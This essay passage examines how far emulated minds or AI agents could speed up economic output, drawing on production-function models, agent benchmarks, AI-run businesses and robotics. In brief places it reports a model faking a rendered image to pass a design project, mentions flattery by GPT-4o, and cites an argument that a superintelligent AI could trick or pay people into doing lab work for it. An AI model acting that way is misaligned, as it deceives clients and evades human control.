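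Barnett uses agriculture and textiles to show why it matters whether σ is above or below 1. Farming became far more productive, but people did not want to eat hundreds of times as much food, so farming's share of the US economy shrank to 1 or 2 per cent. When power looms made British textiles cheaper during the Industrial Revolution, textiles became a larger part of the economy. As remote work became more productive, its share of the economy would shrink like farming's if σ is below 1, or grow like that of textiles if σ is above 1.

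He estimates total output, Y, with a standard formula called a constant elasticity of substitution production function:

Y = A × [αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is the amount of remote labour, N is the amount of on-site labour, and A is general productivity. α is the initial share of remote work, which Barnett estimates at 0.34 from his task labels. The exponent ρ is related to the elasticity σ by σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

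In his pessimistic case σ is 0.5, so ρ is −1. If Y, R and N all start at 1, the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.34/R + 0.66/N)

This has the same form as Amdahl's law, with remote work as the part that speeds up. As R grows, output approaches N/0.66. If the people who lose remote jobs stay idle, N remains 1 and output can rise only to about 1.5 times its original level, however many emulations join the workforce.

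Output rises further if some of those people move to on-site jobs, and Barnett assumes that half do. Of every 100 workers, 34 were remote and 66 were on site, so 17 move and the on-site workforce grows to 83. N is then 83/66, or 1.26, and output rises to about 1.9 times its original level. The formula leaves out the buildings, vehicles and tools that these workers would need, such as a van for an accountant who retrains as an electrician, so the real gain would probably take longer and cost more.

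In Barnett's optimistic case, where σ is 10, output would grow more than tenfold if remote labour increased by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The table applies his formula to several elasticities, assuming that half of the displaced workers move to on-site jobs.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times as much remote labour | Output with 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
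| 0.5 (Barnett's pessimistic case) | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.67 | 2.6 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 5.6 times | 12 times |
| 4 | 26 times | 240 times |
| 10 (Barnett's optimistic case) | 31 times | 300 times |

The share of remote work matters too, though less than the elasticity. The jobs that Dingel and Neiman classify as remote earn 46 per cent of wages, so a model based on pay might set α to 0.46. In the pessimistic case, output would then rise to about 2.4 times its original level if half of the people in those jobs moved to on-site work. It would rise to only about 1.14 times its original level if emulations could take only jobs that are already fully remote, which employ about 12 per cent of full-time staff, and the people replaced stayed idle.

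Barnett imagines tens of billions of digital workers in data centres. Emulations could not supply that much labour on today's hardware. If each emulation needed 20,000 chips and ran at five times human speed, matching ten billion human workers would take two billion emulations and 40 trillion chips. His scenario makes more sense for AI, or for emulations on much better computers.

Even with enough chips, running so many emulations might not be profitable. Suppose an hour's pay equals what one more hour of work adds to output. In the pessimistic case, with 100 times as much remote labour, an hour of remote work that used to earn $50 would earn about 2 cents, while on-site pay would more than double. Owners would stop adding emulations well before that point unless running one cost less than 2 cents an hour. Still, even ten times as much remote labour would raise output to about 1.8 times its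 original level. In the optimistic case, pay for remote work would fall by only about 11 per cent, so owners would have good reason to keep adding emulations.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Barnett considers an elasticity of 0.5 unrealistically low. He takes it from studies of food and other goods, which are hard to substitute because a refrigerator, for example, can't replace food. But many economists would find a value close to 0.5 ordinary. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models of AI-driven growth usually set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67. Jones and Tonetti, economists who study automation, also use a value below 1. In their model, even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite, because the remaining tasks are "weak links" that limit it.

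These models provide limited evidence because the elasticity is an assumption chosen before they are run. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI automation, allows only values below 1 because it was built to study bottlenecks. The elasticity between individual tasks may also differ from the elasticity between remote and on-site work as a whole.

The history of computing gives the low values some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones as saying that computing power became about 100 million times cheaper over half a century while the US economy kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth will speed up only once the vast majority of weak links are automated. But computers still needed someone to decide what to calculate, and an emulation could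 decide that for itself, so emulations may add more than the history of computing suggests.

Apart from the pandemic, Barnett's main evidence for a higher value is research on skilled and unskilled labour. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most put the elasticity between the two at 1 to 3. The review estimated that the true value was closer to 4, because studies with low estimates were more likely to be published. Barnett uses this as a stand-in for the elasticity between remote and on-site work, because remote work is mostly mental. The comparison has a serious flaw: a skilled person can do unskilled work when necessary, as when a restaurant's accountant fills in for a waiter, but an emulation working over the internet can't fill in for on-site workers in this way.

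### What the pandemic showed about remote work

The pandemic seems to offer a direct test, because about a third of American workers suddenly started working remotely. US output fell by about 9 per cent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Because millions of people also stopped working, Barnett thinks the move to remote work by itself may have had almost no effect on output. He concludes that remote work can easily replace on-site work. When he fitted his formula to US data, he got 12.9 for the elasticity, which he says readers should take with "a huge grain of salt".

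An example shows why the formula gives such a high elasticity. Suppose that 5 per cent of people worked at home before the pandemic and 35 per cent did during it. On-site labour then falls from 95 to 65 workers in every 100, and with an elasticity of 0.5 the formula predicts a 28 per cent drop in output. The actual drop was much smaller, so the fitted elasticity has to be much higher than 0.5.

Most people who went home during the pandemic kept doing the same work. When an accountant moves from an office to a kitchen table, the economy has just as much accounting and nursing as before, but the formula counts the move as remote labour replacing on-site labour. Nurses, warehouse staff and supermarket workers still went in. The pandemic therefore did not show what would happen if the economy had 100 times as much accounting and no more nursing. Dingel and Neiman warned in 2020 that jobs people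 can do at home probably depend on jobs they can't.

Schools provide a better test, because online lessons replaced work that teachers normally did in a classroom. Kording and Marinescu cite research showing that lockdowns harmed pupils' results, and that school districts with virtual learning did significantly worse. They argue that better teaching materials can help only so much without a teacher in the room to use them. However, schools are only one industry. They also moved online with almost no preparation, so carefully planned online teaching might do better. Barnett also accepts that official figures may have missed some declines in quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video.

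Barnett's other explanation for the small fall in output is that a large share of work may always have been possible to do remotely, and people went to the office for a small gain in productivity. This is more convincing, and Kording and Marinescu note that 60 per cent of workers could telework at the height of the pandemic. Barnett says it hardly matters which explanation is right, because automating remote work would have a very large effect either way. But the size of the effect would be quite different. If remote work made up 60 per cent of the economy and the elasticity was 0.5, unlimited remote labour would raise output about 4.4 times, assuming half of the displaced workers moved to non-remote work. Under the same assumptions, output would rise tenfold only if 75 per cent of all work were remote.

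The pandemic is therefore better evidence for a larger share of remote work than for a high elasticity. If the elasticity is between 0.5 and 1, unlimited remote labour would probably multiply output by between two and twelve, and the higher figures would require an enormous number of digital workers.

The elasticity may also rise over time. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks, and expects annual growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. Companies do change which tasks they need. Online shops replaced many sales assistants with websites, but they had to hire people to pack boxes and drive vans. Similarly, an emulated engineer could inspect a building site by video call, but someone would have to walk round the site holding the phone.

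## How much faster AI agents finish remote work today

AI agents read and write much faster than people, but their speed advantage in finishing work is much smaller. On office tasks that take a person an hour or two, the best agents need between a sixth and half of that time, and they often leave part of the task undone. Some engineers have used AI agents to rewrite large programs several times faster than a team could have by hand. Agents lose much of their advantage through mistakes, most of which a competent emulation would not make. They also lose time waiting for slow software and for people to steer or check their work, and an emulation would face the same delays.

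### Reading and writing speed

Adults typically type about 50 words a minute. Language models work in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on short tasks at an ordinary computer desktop. The model generated about 1,600 tokens per task and took 90 seconds. The computer spent 13 of those seconds carrying out the model's actions and sending back pictures of the screen. Over the other 77 seconds, the model averaged more than 20 tokens a second, or more than 900 words a minute, about 18 times as fast as a typical adult types. Its true writing speed was higher, because it spent some of that time processing the pictures.

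The gap in reading speed is wider. Some models can take in a million tokens at once in minutes, while a person would need 52 hours of nonstop reading. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 96 per cent on a test of finding particular passages in texts of roughly half a million to a million tokens.

An emulation would read and type k times as fast as its original. If k were 5, which might be about the highest value possible on today's chips, it would read 1,200 words a minute and type 250, both slower than AI models already on sale.

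Customers can pay for more speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token, and OpenAI charges double for up to twice the speed. Hanson expected a given amount of thought to cost about the same at any speed up to a very high limit, but doubling the speed of these models roughly doubles the price. This is only weak evidence against him, because prices also reflect what customers will pay.

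### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete entire projects to a client's satisfaction. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include 3D animation, architecture, video, product design and data analysis. Each comes with a brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's result. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The mean time was 28.9 hours, because some projects took more than 100.

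Human evaluators compare the agent's result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score, at 15.8 per cent, and in November its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3 per cent. Anthropic lists two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at about 21 per cent.

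These scores do not measure speed, but agents in the July tests had up to 24 hours of clock time per project, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A freelancer working eight-hour days would need more than three and a half days for a project of average length, so an agent that passed would usually have delivered a long project sooner. The models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. They were no less likely to succeed on long projects than on short ones, although they failed at some jobs that a skilled person can do quickly, such as transcribing music.

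Failures greatly reduce the time a client would save. Suppose a client gives every project to Fable 5.2 and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. Even if the agent took no time and the client could spot a bad result instantly, the freelancer would still have to do 58.7 per cent of the work. By Amdahl's law, the client would get the projects only 1.7 times as fast on average.

An emulated professional could beat this at a modest speed. If it could do every project in its trade, then at a k of 5 it would deliver them all five times as fast as a person. But at the $8,000 per subjective hour estimated earlier for today's chips, the computing for a median project would cost $92,000, compared with the $200 the client paid the freelancer.

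Most of the agents' failures came from a lack of skill. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that in early tests, 46 per cent of failed projects were of poor quality, some of them childlike, and 36 per cent were incomplete. Some showed a house that changed shape from one picture to the next. The July models made subtler mistakes. Fable 5 designed a much better engagement ring than earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were still too crude for professional work. An emulated jewellery designer would know how to draw prongs, but might be no better than Fable 5 at animating an advertisement.

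We can learn much less about waiting from the index, because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to clients, such as tutoring, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also left out physical work. In the remaining projects, p, the share of the job that speeds up, is therefore unusually close to 1. An emulation's results on them would show how fast it could work when it didn't have to wait.

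Brand and Burnham (2026) make a similar criticism in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* They expect AI that scores higher on the index to be more useful, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over whole professions. Their employer, Epoch AI, has since tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. These tasks require the models to find much of the background themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65 per cent of the available marks. Hong (2026) describes a later test of six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. An emulation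 of an Epoch employee would presumably meet that standard from the start.

### Time spent checking the work

OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, shows how much a claim about speed depends on who checks the result. The professionals had an average of 14 years' experience. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, Claude Opus 4.1, the leading model in OpenAI's original paper, did at least as well as the professional in about 47 per cent of comparisons. Models have improved a good deal since then. GDPval's tasks came with detailed instructions, while the briefs in the Remote Labor Index were often vague. The Windfall Trust suggests this is one reason models did so much better on GDPval.

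When OpenAI announced GDPval in September 2025, it estimated that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than the experts. These figures covered only the models' running time and usage fees, not the time people would spend checking the answers, correcting them and fitting them into the rest of their work. When OpenAI's researchers added time for an expert to review each answer and redo the bad ones, the speedup fell to less than twofold.

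Checking and redoing a model's work can remove most of the gain from its speed. A model that is 100 times faster than an expert does a seven-hour task in about four minutes. If someone then needs an hour to check the answer, the customer waits 64 minutes, so the job is only 6.6 times as fast even if the answer is always right. If the expert has to redo half of the answers from scratch, the average wait rises to more than four and a half hours, which is only about 1.5 times as fast as the expert working alone. An emulation as capable as the expert would rarely need its work redone, but a customer who insisted on the hour of checking would still have to wait for it.

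Automatic checking would remove that hour, but it isn't yet reliable for this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for older models matched that of the human evaluators. On two newer models, the judge passed two to three times as many projects as people did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look around, and agents still do that kind of computer work badly.

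### Where agents lose time on ordinary screens

Agents that use a mouse and keyboard were at first far slower than people. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) studied agents on OSWorld, a collection of short desktop tasks. An agent took 12 minutes to change two paragraphs to double spacing, which a person with basic computer skills should manage in under 30 seconds. One agent spent about 87 per cent of its time planning each step and reviewing the previous one, and about 3 per cent taking screenshots and clicking. The leading agents also took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. Because they reread the history of the task before every step, late steps could take three times as long as early ones.

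Tests of other agents in 2026 still found them slower than people. *OSExpert* (2026) reports that agents took about 5 to 50 times as long as human experts on complex tasks in professional software, partly because they replanned after every change on the screen. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual parts of an interface, the fastest agent took 3.7 times as long as a person and the slowest took 21.5 times as long. Both agents ran on small, cheap models.

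The best current models have caught up with people on OSWorld tasks. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra took a mean of 90 seconds per task and scored an average of 91 per cent. A person takes a median of about two minutes, and the usual human reference score is 72 per cent. The comparison is approximate, because the tests used a selection of 50 tasks and the model's time is a mean rather than a median.

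Agents save more time on longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes 108 jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must claim expenses through an old company website, find the right amounts among receipts, bank records and emails, and notice a message that changes the claim halfway through. Aggarwal and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra averaged about 15 minutes per job, roughly a sixth of the human time. OpenAI reports about 40 minutes under different settings. An emulation with a k of 5 would need at least 19 minutes, so the fastest agents already do this kind of work at about the pace of an emulation on today's chips.

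However, the agents don't finish all of the work. GPT-6 Astra scored 75 per cent in the 15-minute runs, including credit for partly finished jobs. In OSWorld 2.0's own tests in June, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 55 per cent of the credit but fully completed only 21 per cent of the jobs. The agents knew how to operate the software, but they forgot instructions, overlooked messages that arrived during the task and skipped final checks. A person would have to find and fix whatever an agent had missed, which could easily use up the time saved.

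The agents also guessed when they should have asked the user. An emulated office worker would be more likely to ask, and then have to wait for the answer. *OSWorld 2.0* provides a simulated user to answer questions, so its timings leave out the hour or more that a busy manager might take to reply.

Aggarwal and colleagues also recorded how much time the software itself takes. If GPT-6 Astra thought instantly but still waited 13 seconds for the computer, it would finish a 90-second task about 7 times as fast. But most of those 13 seconds came from the tools connecting the model to the desktop, which took two to three seconds to return a picture after each action. When the researchers built a connection that took less than 0.03 seconds, the wait fell from 13 seconds to a third of a second.

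The agent then became slower, taking 99 seconds per task instead of 90. It now received some pictures before the program had reacted to its last action. For example, after opening a "Save As" window, it received a picture without the window and took nearly six seconds to request another, when waiting a tenth of a second would have been enough. An emulation, like a person, would soon learn to allow for the delay. GPT-6 Astra needed about six rounds of actions per task. With a tenth of a second's wait after each, a very fast emulation might finish the task in about a second. Programs on the emulation's own computer would therefore allow speed-ups of around 100, rather than the 7 that the first timing suggested.

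According to *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), an agent usually needs half a second to two seconds to reconsider a step, while loading a large web page or waiting for a server often takes several seconds. An agent can therefore save time by thinking longer if this avoids a pointless search. Aggarwal and colleagues saw the same effect when they raised the reasoning setting of a small Google model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, from low to medium. The model wrote more than twice as much text but needed 33 steps per task instead of 56, and its average time fell from 492 seconds to 268. A fast emulation would have even more reason to plan carefully, because its planning would take almost no clock time.

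Agents can also avoid the screen altogether. *Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling* (2026) describes a system that turns a web task into a short program and runs it. The system was 10.4 times as fast as Browser-Use, a popular tool for web agents. Better design also helps agents that keep using the screen. In *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), an agent redesigned to write fewer explanations to itself and find buttons with a small, fast program took 85.5 per cent less time in total, making it about 7 times as fast. An emulated programmer could also write a script for a repetitive task, but would gain little from the redesign, since people don't normally write explanations before each click.

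### Large software projects

The most impressive gains outside tests have come from rewriting existing programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes converting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude converted the original's roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days. GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that one engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work, and that the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. By that estimate, GitHub finished three and a half to seven times as fast, with far less human labour.

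Neither engineer could have read all the new code carefully. A common guideline for code review is no more than about 400 lines an hour. At that pace, 800,000 lines would take 2,000 hours, or nearly a year of full-time work, and even Bun's original 535,000 lines would take nearly eight months. The projects could go faster because they were rewrites. In a rewrite, the old program already does what the new one should do, so engineers can run both and compare the results automatically. An emulated programmer would benefit in the same way. But someone writing a new program for a client has no old version to compare it with, and may have to wait for the client to try it and report problems.

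People are still involved in most everyday programming at Google DeepMind. In *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Decrypt reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure doesn't measure how much of the work people did, because a change counts the same whether an engineer spent a day on it or typed one sentence of advice. But waiting for even one sentence can cause a long delay if the engineer has gone home for the night.

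According to a summary by the Windfall Trust, the economist Philip Trammell argues that automation may have little effect until it covers most of a chain of tasks, and then suddenly have a large effect. This resembles Jones's point about weak links. An emulation might cover most of the chain sooner than an AI agent, since a person who can do one task in an accountant's day can usually do the next one too, and the work would not have to change hands.

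In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, this would let them do their usual work about 1.2 times as fast. About 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. An emulated scientist who could think of hypotheses faster would probably add to the same backlog. The survey answers are the scientists' own estimates, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

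### Which delays an emulation would share

The table sorts these delays by whether an emulation of a competent professional would face them.

| Cause of delay | What happened with AI agents | Would an emulation face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary steps | Leading agents in 2025 took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many as they needed | Mostly no |
| Poor or unfinished work | Fable 5.2 fell short on 58.7% of freelance projects | Mostly no, within its own trade |
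| Thinking | GPT-6 Astra used up to 77 of the 90 seconds in a short desktop task | Yes, but k times less than a person |
| Slow software | The computer used the other 13 seconds | Yes, unless someone improved the connection |
| Steering and review | People took part in 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind | Yes, though perhaps less often |
| Experiments | Backlogs of untested hypotheses grew for 41% of scientists | Yes |

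The first two causes account for most of the time agents lost in controlled tests, so those tests probably understate an emulation's speed. But test designers usually remove delays from clients, managers and office hours, which overstates how fast any digital worker would be in a real job. The rewrites and the scientists' survey include these delays, but they combine the effects of slow people and imperfect AI, which nobody has measured separately.

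How much review an emulation's work would need depends partly on how much its employer trusts it. A company might let an emulated accountant send out routine letters unchecked if it already trusted the original to do so. Trust would help an emulated programmer less, because many software companies have a colleague review every change, even one by their best engineer. Suppose a programmer writes four changes a day and each takes half an hour to review. An emulation of that programmer running at 100 times human speed would write 400 a day, and reviewing them would take 25 people working full time. The company could give the reviewing to other emulations if it was willing to release software that no human had read.

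## Physical tasks: hired people, robots and laboratories

An emulation without a body could get a lot of physical work done by paying people. AI agents have hired baristas, shop assistants and couriers, though people had to help with nearly all of these ventures. Hired people work at their usual speed, so an emulation that thought 1,000 times faster than a person couldn't get a parcel across a city any sooner. Robots might eventually remove some of the delay, but in 2026 they are still clumsy at unfamiliar jobs. Some researchers nevertheless expect people directed by AI, and later robots, to double industrial output every year or so.

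### Paying people and asking favours

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could pay, trick or ask people to act for it. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* gives a recent example. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, large numbers of users demanded it back, which surprised some of the company's researchers. The model had only flattered users, without trying to recruit anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory, and no robots.

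The example shows that people will make a small effort for software they like. Working night shifts in a laboratory is a much bigger favour than spending a few minutes complaining online. An emulation might do better than a chatbot, since the original person's friends and colleagues might be willing to help, but it would have to pay people for most jobs.

RentAHuman, a website that opened on 1 February 2026, lets AI agents hire people to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* explains that people list their skills and hourly rates and receive cryptocurrency when the job is done. An agent can search the profiles and message someone suitable, or post a task and wait for applications.

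At first the site had many more willing workers than finished jobs. It claimed over 70,000 registered people, but Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. Thirty people applied to collect a parcel from a post office for $40, but nobody collected it. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing.

By its own count, the site has since grown to more than 500,000 registered people in over a hundred countries, according to heise online's *Rent a human*. Semafor reports more than 11,000 job adverts, including one that offered $30 an hour for counting pigeons in Washington. If both figures are right, there are about 45 people for every advert. But people as well as AI agents post adverts, and some of the adverts are nonsense, so these totals don't show how much hiring the agents do. In Semafor's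 clearest example, an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more.

An emulation could hire someone for a physical task through an ordinary courier company. It could write the advert and read thirty applications in seconds, but it would then have to wait, like any other customer, for the chosen person to reply, travel and do the job.

Events organized by AI agents also depend on volunteers. In 2025, several AI agents organized the storytelling evening that Yudkowsky and Soares mention. About two dozen people came to a San Francisco park for it, and a human volunteer hosted.

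### Shops and a café run by AI

Running a business is a harder test than ordering beer, because the agent has to keep directing people for months. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents on real work, has set up several businesses run by AI, the first with Anthropic. The table shows what the AI and the people did in three of them.

| Business | What the AI did | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
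| Small shops in Anthropic's offices, second phase, 2025 | Chose stock, set prices, dealt with customers | Approved purchases, delivered goods, filled shelves, undid bad deals | Few loss-making weeks after a poor start |
| Andon Market, San Francisco, 2026 | Chose stock, prices and opening hours, picked the staff | Signed the lease, got the permits, paid the staff, served customers | About $13,000 lost by April, and no profit by August |
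| Andon Café, Stockholm, 2026 | Arranged electricity, internet, suppliers, staff and a permit for outdoor seating | Made and served the food and coffee | $5,700 in sales and over $16,000 spent in the first weeks |

The office shops did best. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) attributes much of their improvement to procedures. The first version of the shopkeeper, an agent based on Claude, quoted low prices and optimistic delivery times as soon as anyone asked for something. When Anthropic made the shopkeeper check both before answering, it quoted higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery times. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support".

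Andon Market began with a $100,000 budget and a lease of $7,500 a month. According to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, the shop's AI manager, Luna, calculated that the shop needed sales of about $500 a day to cover its monthly costs. Luna offered one applicant $21 an hour, and he negotiated a raise to $24. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna listed decisions that needed approval from people at Andon Labs, including changes to opening hours and large purchases. Faster thinking would not shorten the wait for these approvals.

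Luna could also be slower than a human manager. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then forgotten it. It recommended dismissing the employee only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and people at the company then reviewed and carried out the decision. One of the company's founders said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

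Mona, the café's manager, had similar trouble with its memory. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that it bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and on some days ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode (Willison 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* adds that a barista had to come in on his day off to receive a delivery at five in the morning.

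Much of the café's early spending went on one-time setup costs, so the first weeks were a harsh test. But in November, Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

An emulation of an experienced café manager would know about eggs and ovens and would remember what it had ordered last week, so these failures are weak evidence of how well an emulation would do. The businesses are better evidence of how much physical work remains after someone automates the management. In a café, nearly all of it remains. If ten customers come in a day, a manager who thinks 1,000 times faster will not sell them coffee any sooner.

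However, the fast manager could run more cafés. Suppose a human manager spends six hours a day on orders, accounts and planning, and two hours talking to staff. An emulation running at 100 times human speed would finish the six hours of work in less than four minutes, but the conversations would still take two hours. It could manage nearly four cafés in an eight-hour day, and would need helpers or copies to manage more.

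### What more hands can and cannot speed up

A rich emulation could hire hundreds of people at once. This helps when a job divides into separate pieces, but some physical steps take the same time however many people work on them. The table gives some examples.

| Physical job | One hired worker | 100 hired workers |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1,000 shop fronts, at six minutes each | 100 hours | 1 hour |
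| Carry one parcel across a city | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Wait for concrete to reach its rated strength | 28 days | 28 days |
| Grow a thousand times as many cells, if they double once a day | 10 days | 10 days |

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience the ten days of cell growth as about 27 years, so it could plan the next step long before the cells were ready.

Spending more money can sometimes shorten the wait. Builders can use concrete that hardens faster, and a biologist can start with more cells. Starting with eight times as many saves three doublings, or three days in this example. Amodei expects intelligence to loosen physical limits in this way. An emulation would have time to look for many such methods, but for some tasks there may be none, or none it can afford.

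### Robots

Robots are another way to get physical work done. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024. Most work in factories, repeating a fixed set of movements very reliably. General-purpose robots are much rarer. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, guessed that companies were making perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year, and compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

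Robots have improved since. Damon Binder, a researcher at the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, notes that they can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder argues that poor control has held robots back more than poor hardware. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. A machine with a competent operator can therefore do skilled work, and an emulation of that operator should be able to use the same controls.

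Yudkowsky and Soares also think software is the main obstacle. A recent public trial suggests that this obstacle remains. On 2 and 3 November 2026, six humanoid robots from the Chinese company AgiBot staffed a working convenience store in Shanghai for 24 hours. According to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026), two of them were removed from their jobs for poor performance. AgiBot itself broadcast the event, so it presumably chose tasks it expected the robots to manage.

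Operating a robot directly would waste most of an emulation's speed. If a cup slipped off a counter, it would probably break before a full-sized robot's arm could catch it, however quickly the emulation reacted. A simple program inside the robot could handle such reflexes better, leaving the emulation to decide what the robot should do next.

Direct control would also be very expensive. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot, working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour, would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The calculation leaves out the cost of the mind controlling the robot. On today's chips, the computers for one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, or $40 million over those six weeks. Even if the emulation ran at five times human speed and could switch between five robots, the computers would cost $8 million per robot over the same period.

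The emulation would spend much less time if it programmed a robot and then left it to work. In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic timed two teams of its researchers, eight people in all and none of them robotics experts, as they tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team that could use Claude took about half as long as the other.

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the job to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, in a follow-up also titled *Project Fetch*. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, it took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. The model worked alone, except that a researcher plugged the laptop into the robot dog, typed the first instruction, approved commands and let it go on to each new task.

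The model was about 19 times as fast as the quicker team, but the teams were novices, and the tasks were mostly connecting to sensors and writing programs, so the robot dog's own speed hardly mattered. When the model had to make the dog bring back the ball, it got the dog behind the ball but pushed too clumsily to bring it back. After some practice, the human teams could do this with a hand controller by watching where the ball went and correcting each push. A colleague who knew more about robotics programmed the dog to fetch by itself. An emulation of that colleague might have finished the whole job, but its speed would have depended more on how many test runs the dog needed than on how fast the emulation could type.

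### Laboratories that run by remote control

Many laboratories use robots to move measured drops of liquid between dishes, and some accept orders over the internet. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported one of the largest tests of AI in such a laboratory. The model GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory made the mixtures and sent the measured results back to the model, which designed the next batch.

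The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40 per cent compared with the previous best method. People still prepared and loaded the chemicals and helped improve the procedures. The experiment covered only one protein, which was easy to measure.

Laboratory work with solid materials involves similar waits. In 2023, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used robots to mix powders, heat them and examine the products. Its developers reported that it made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, although other chemists disputed whether the compounds were new. A faster designer would not have shortened the hours that the powders needed in a furnace.

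The number of rounds matters more for speed than the number of experiments. Each round included an average of about 6,000 of GPT-5's mixtures. The laboratory could work on many of them at the same time, but each round had to wait for the results of the previous one. An emulated scientist could make the gap between rounds very short. It could also use fewer rounds by running more experiments in each.

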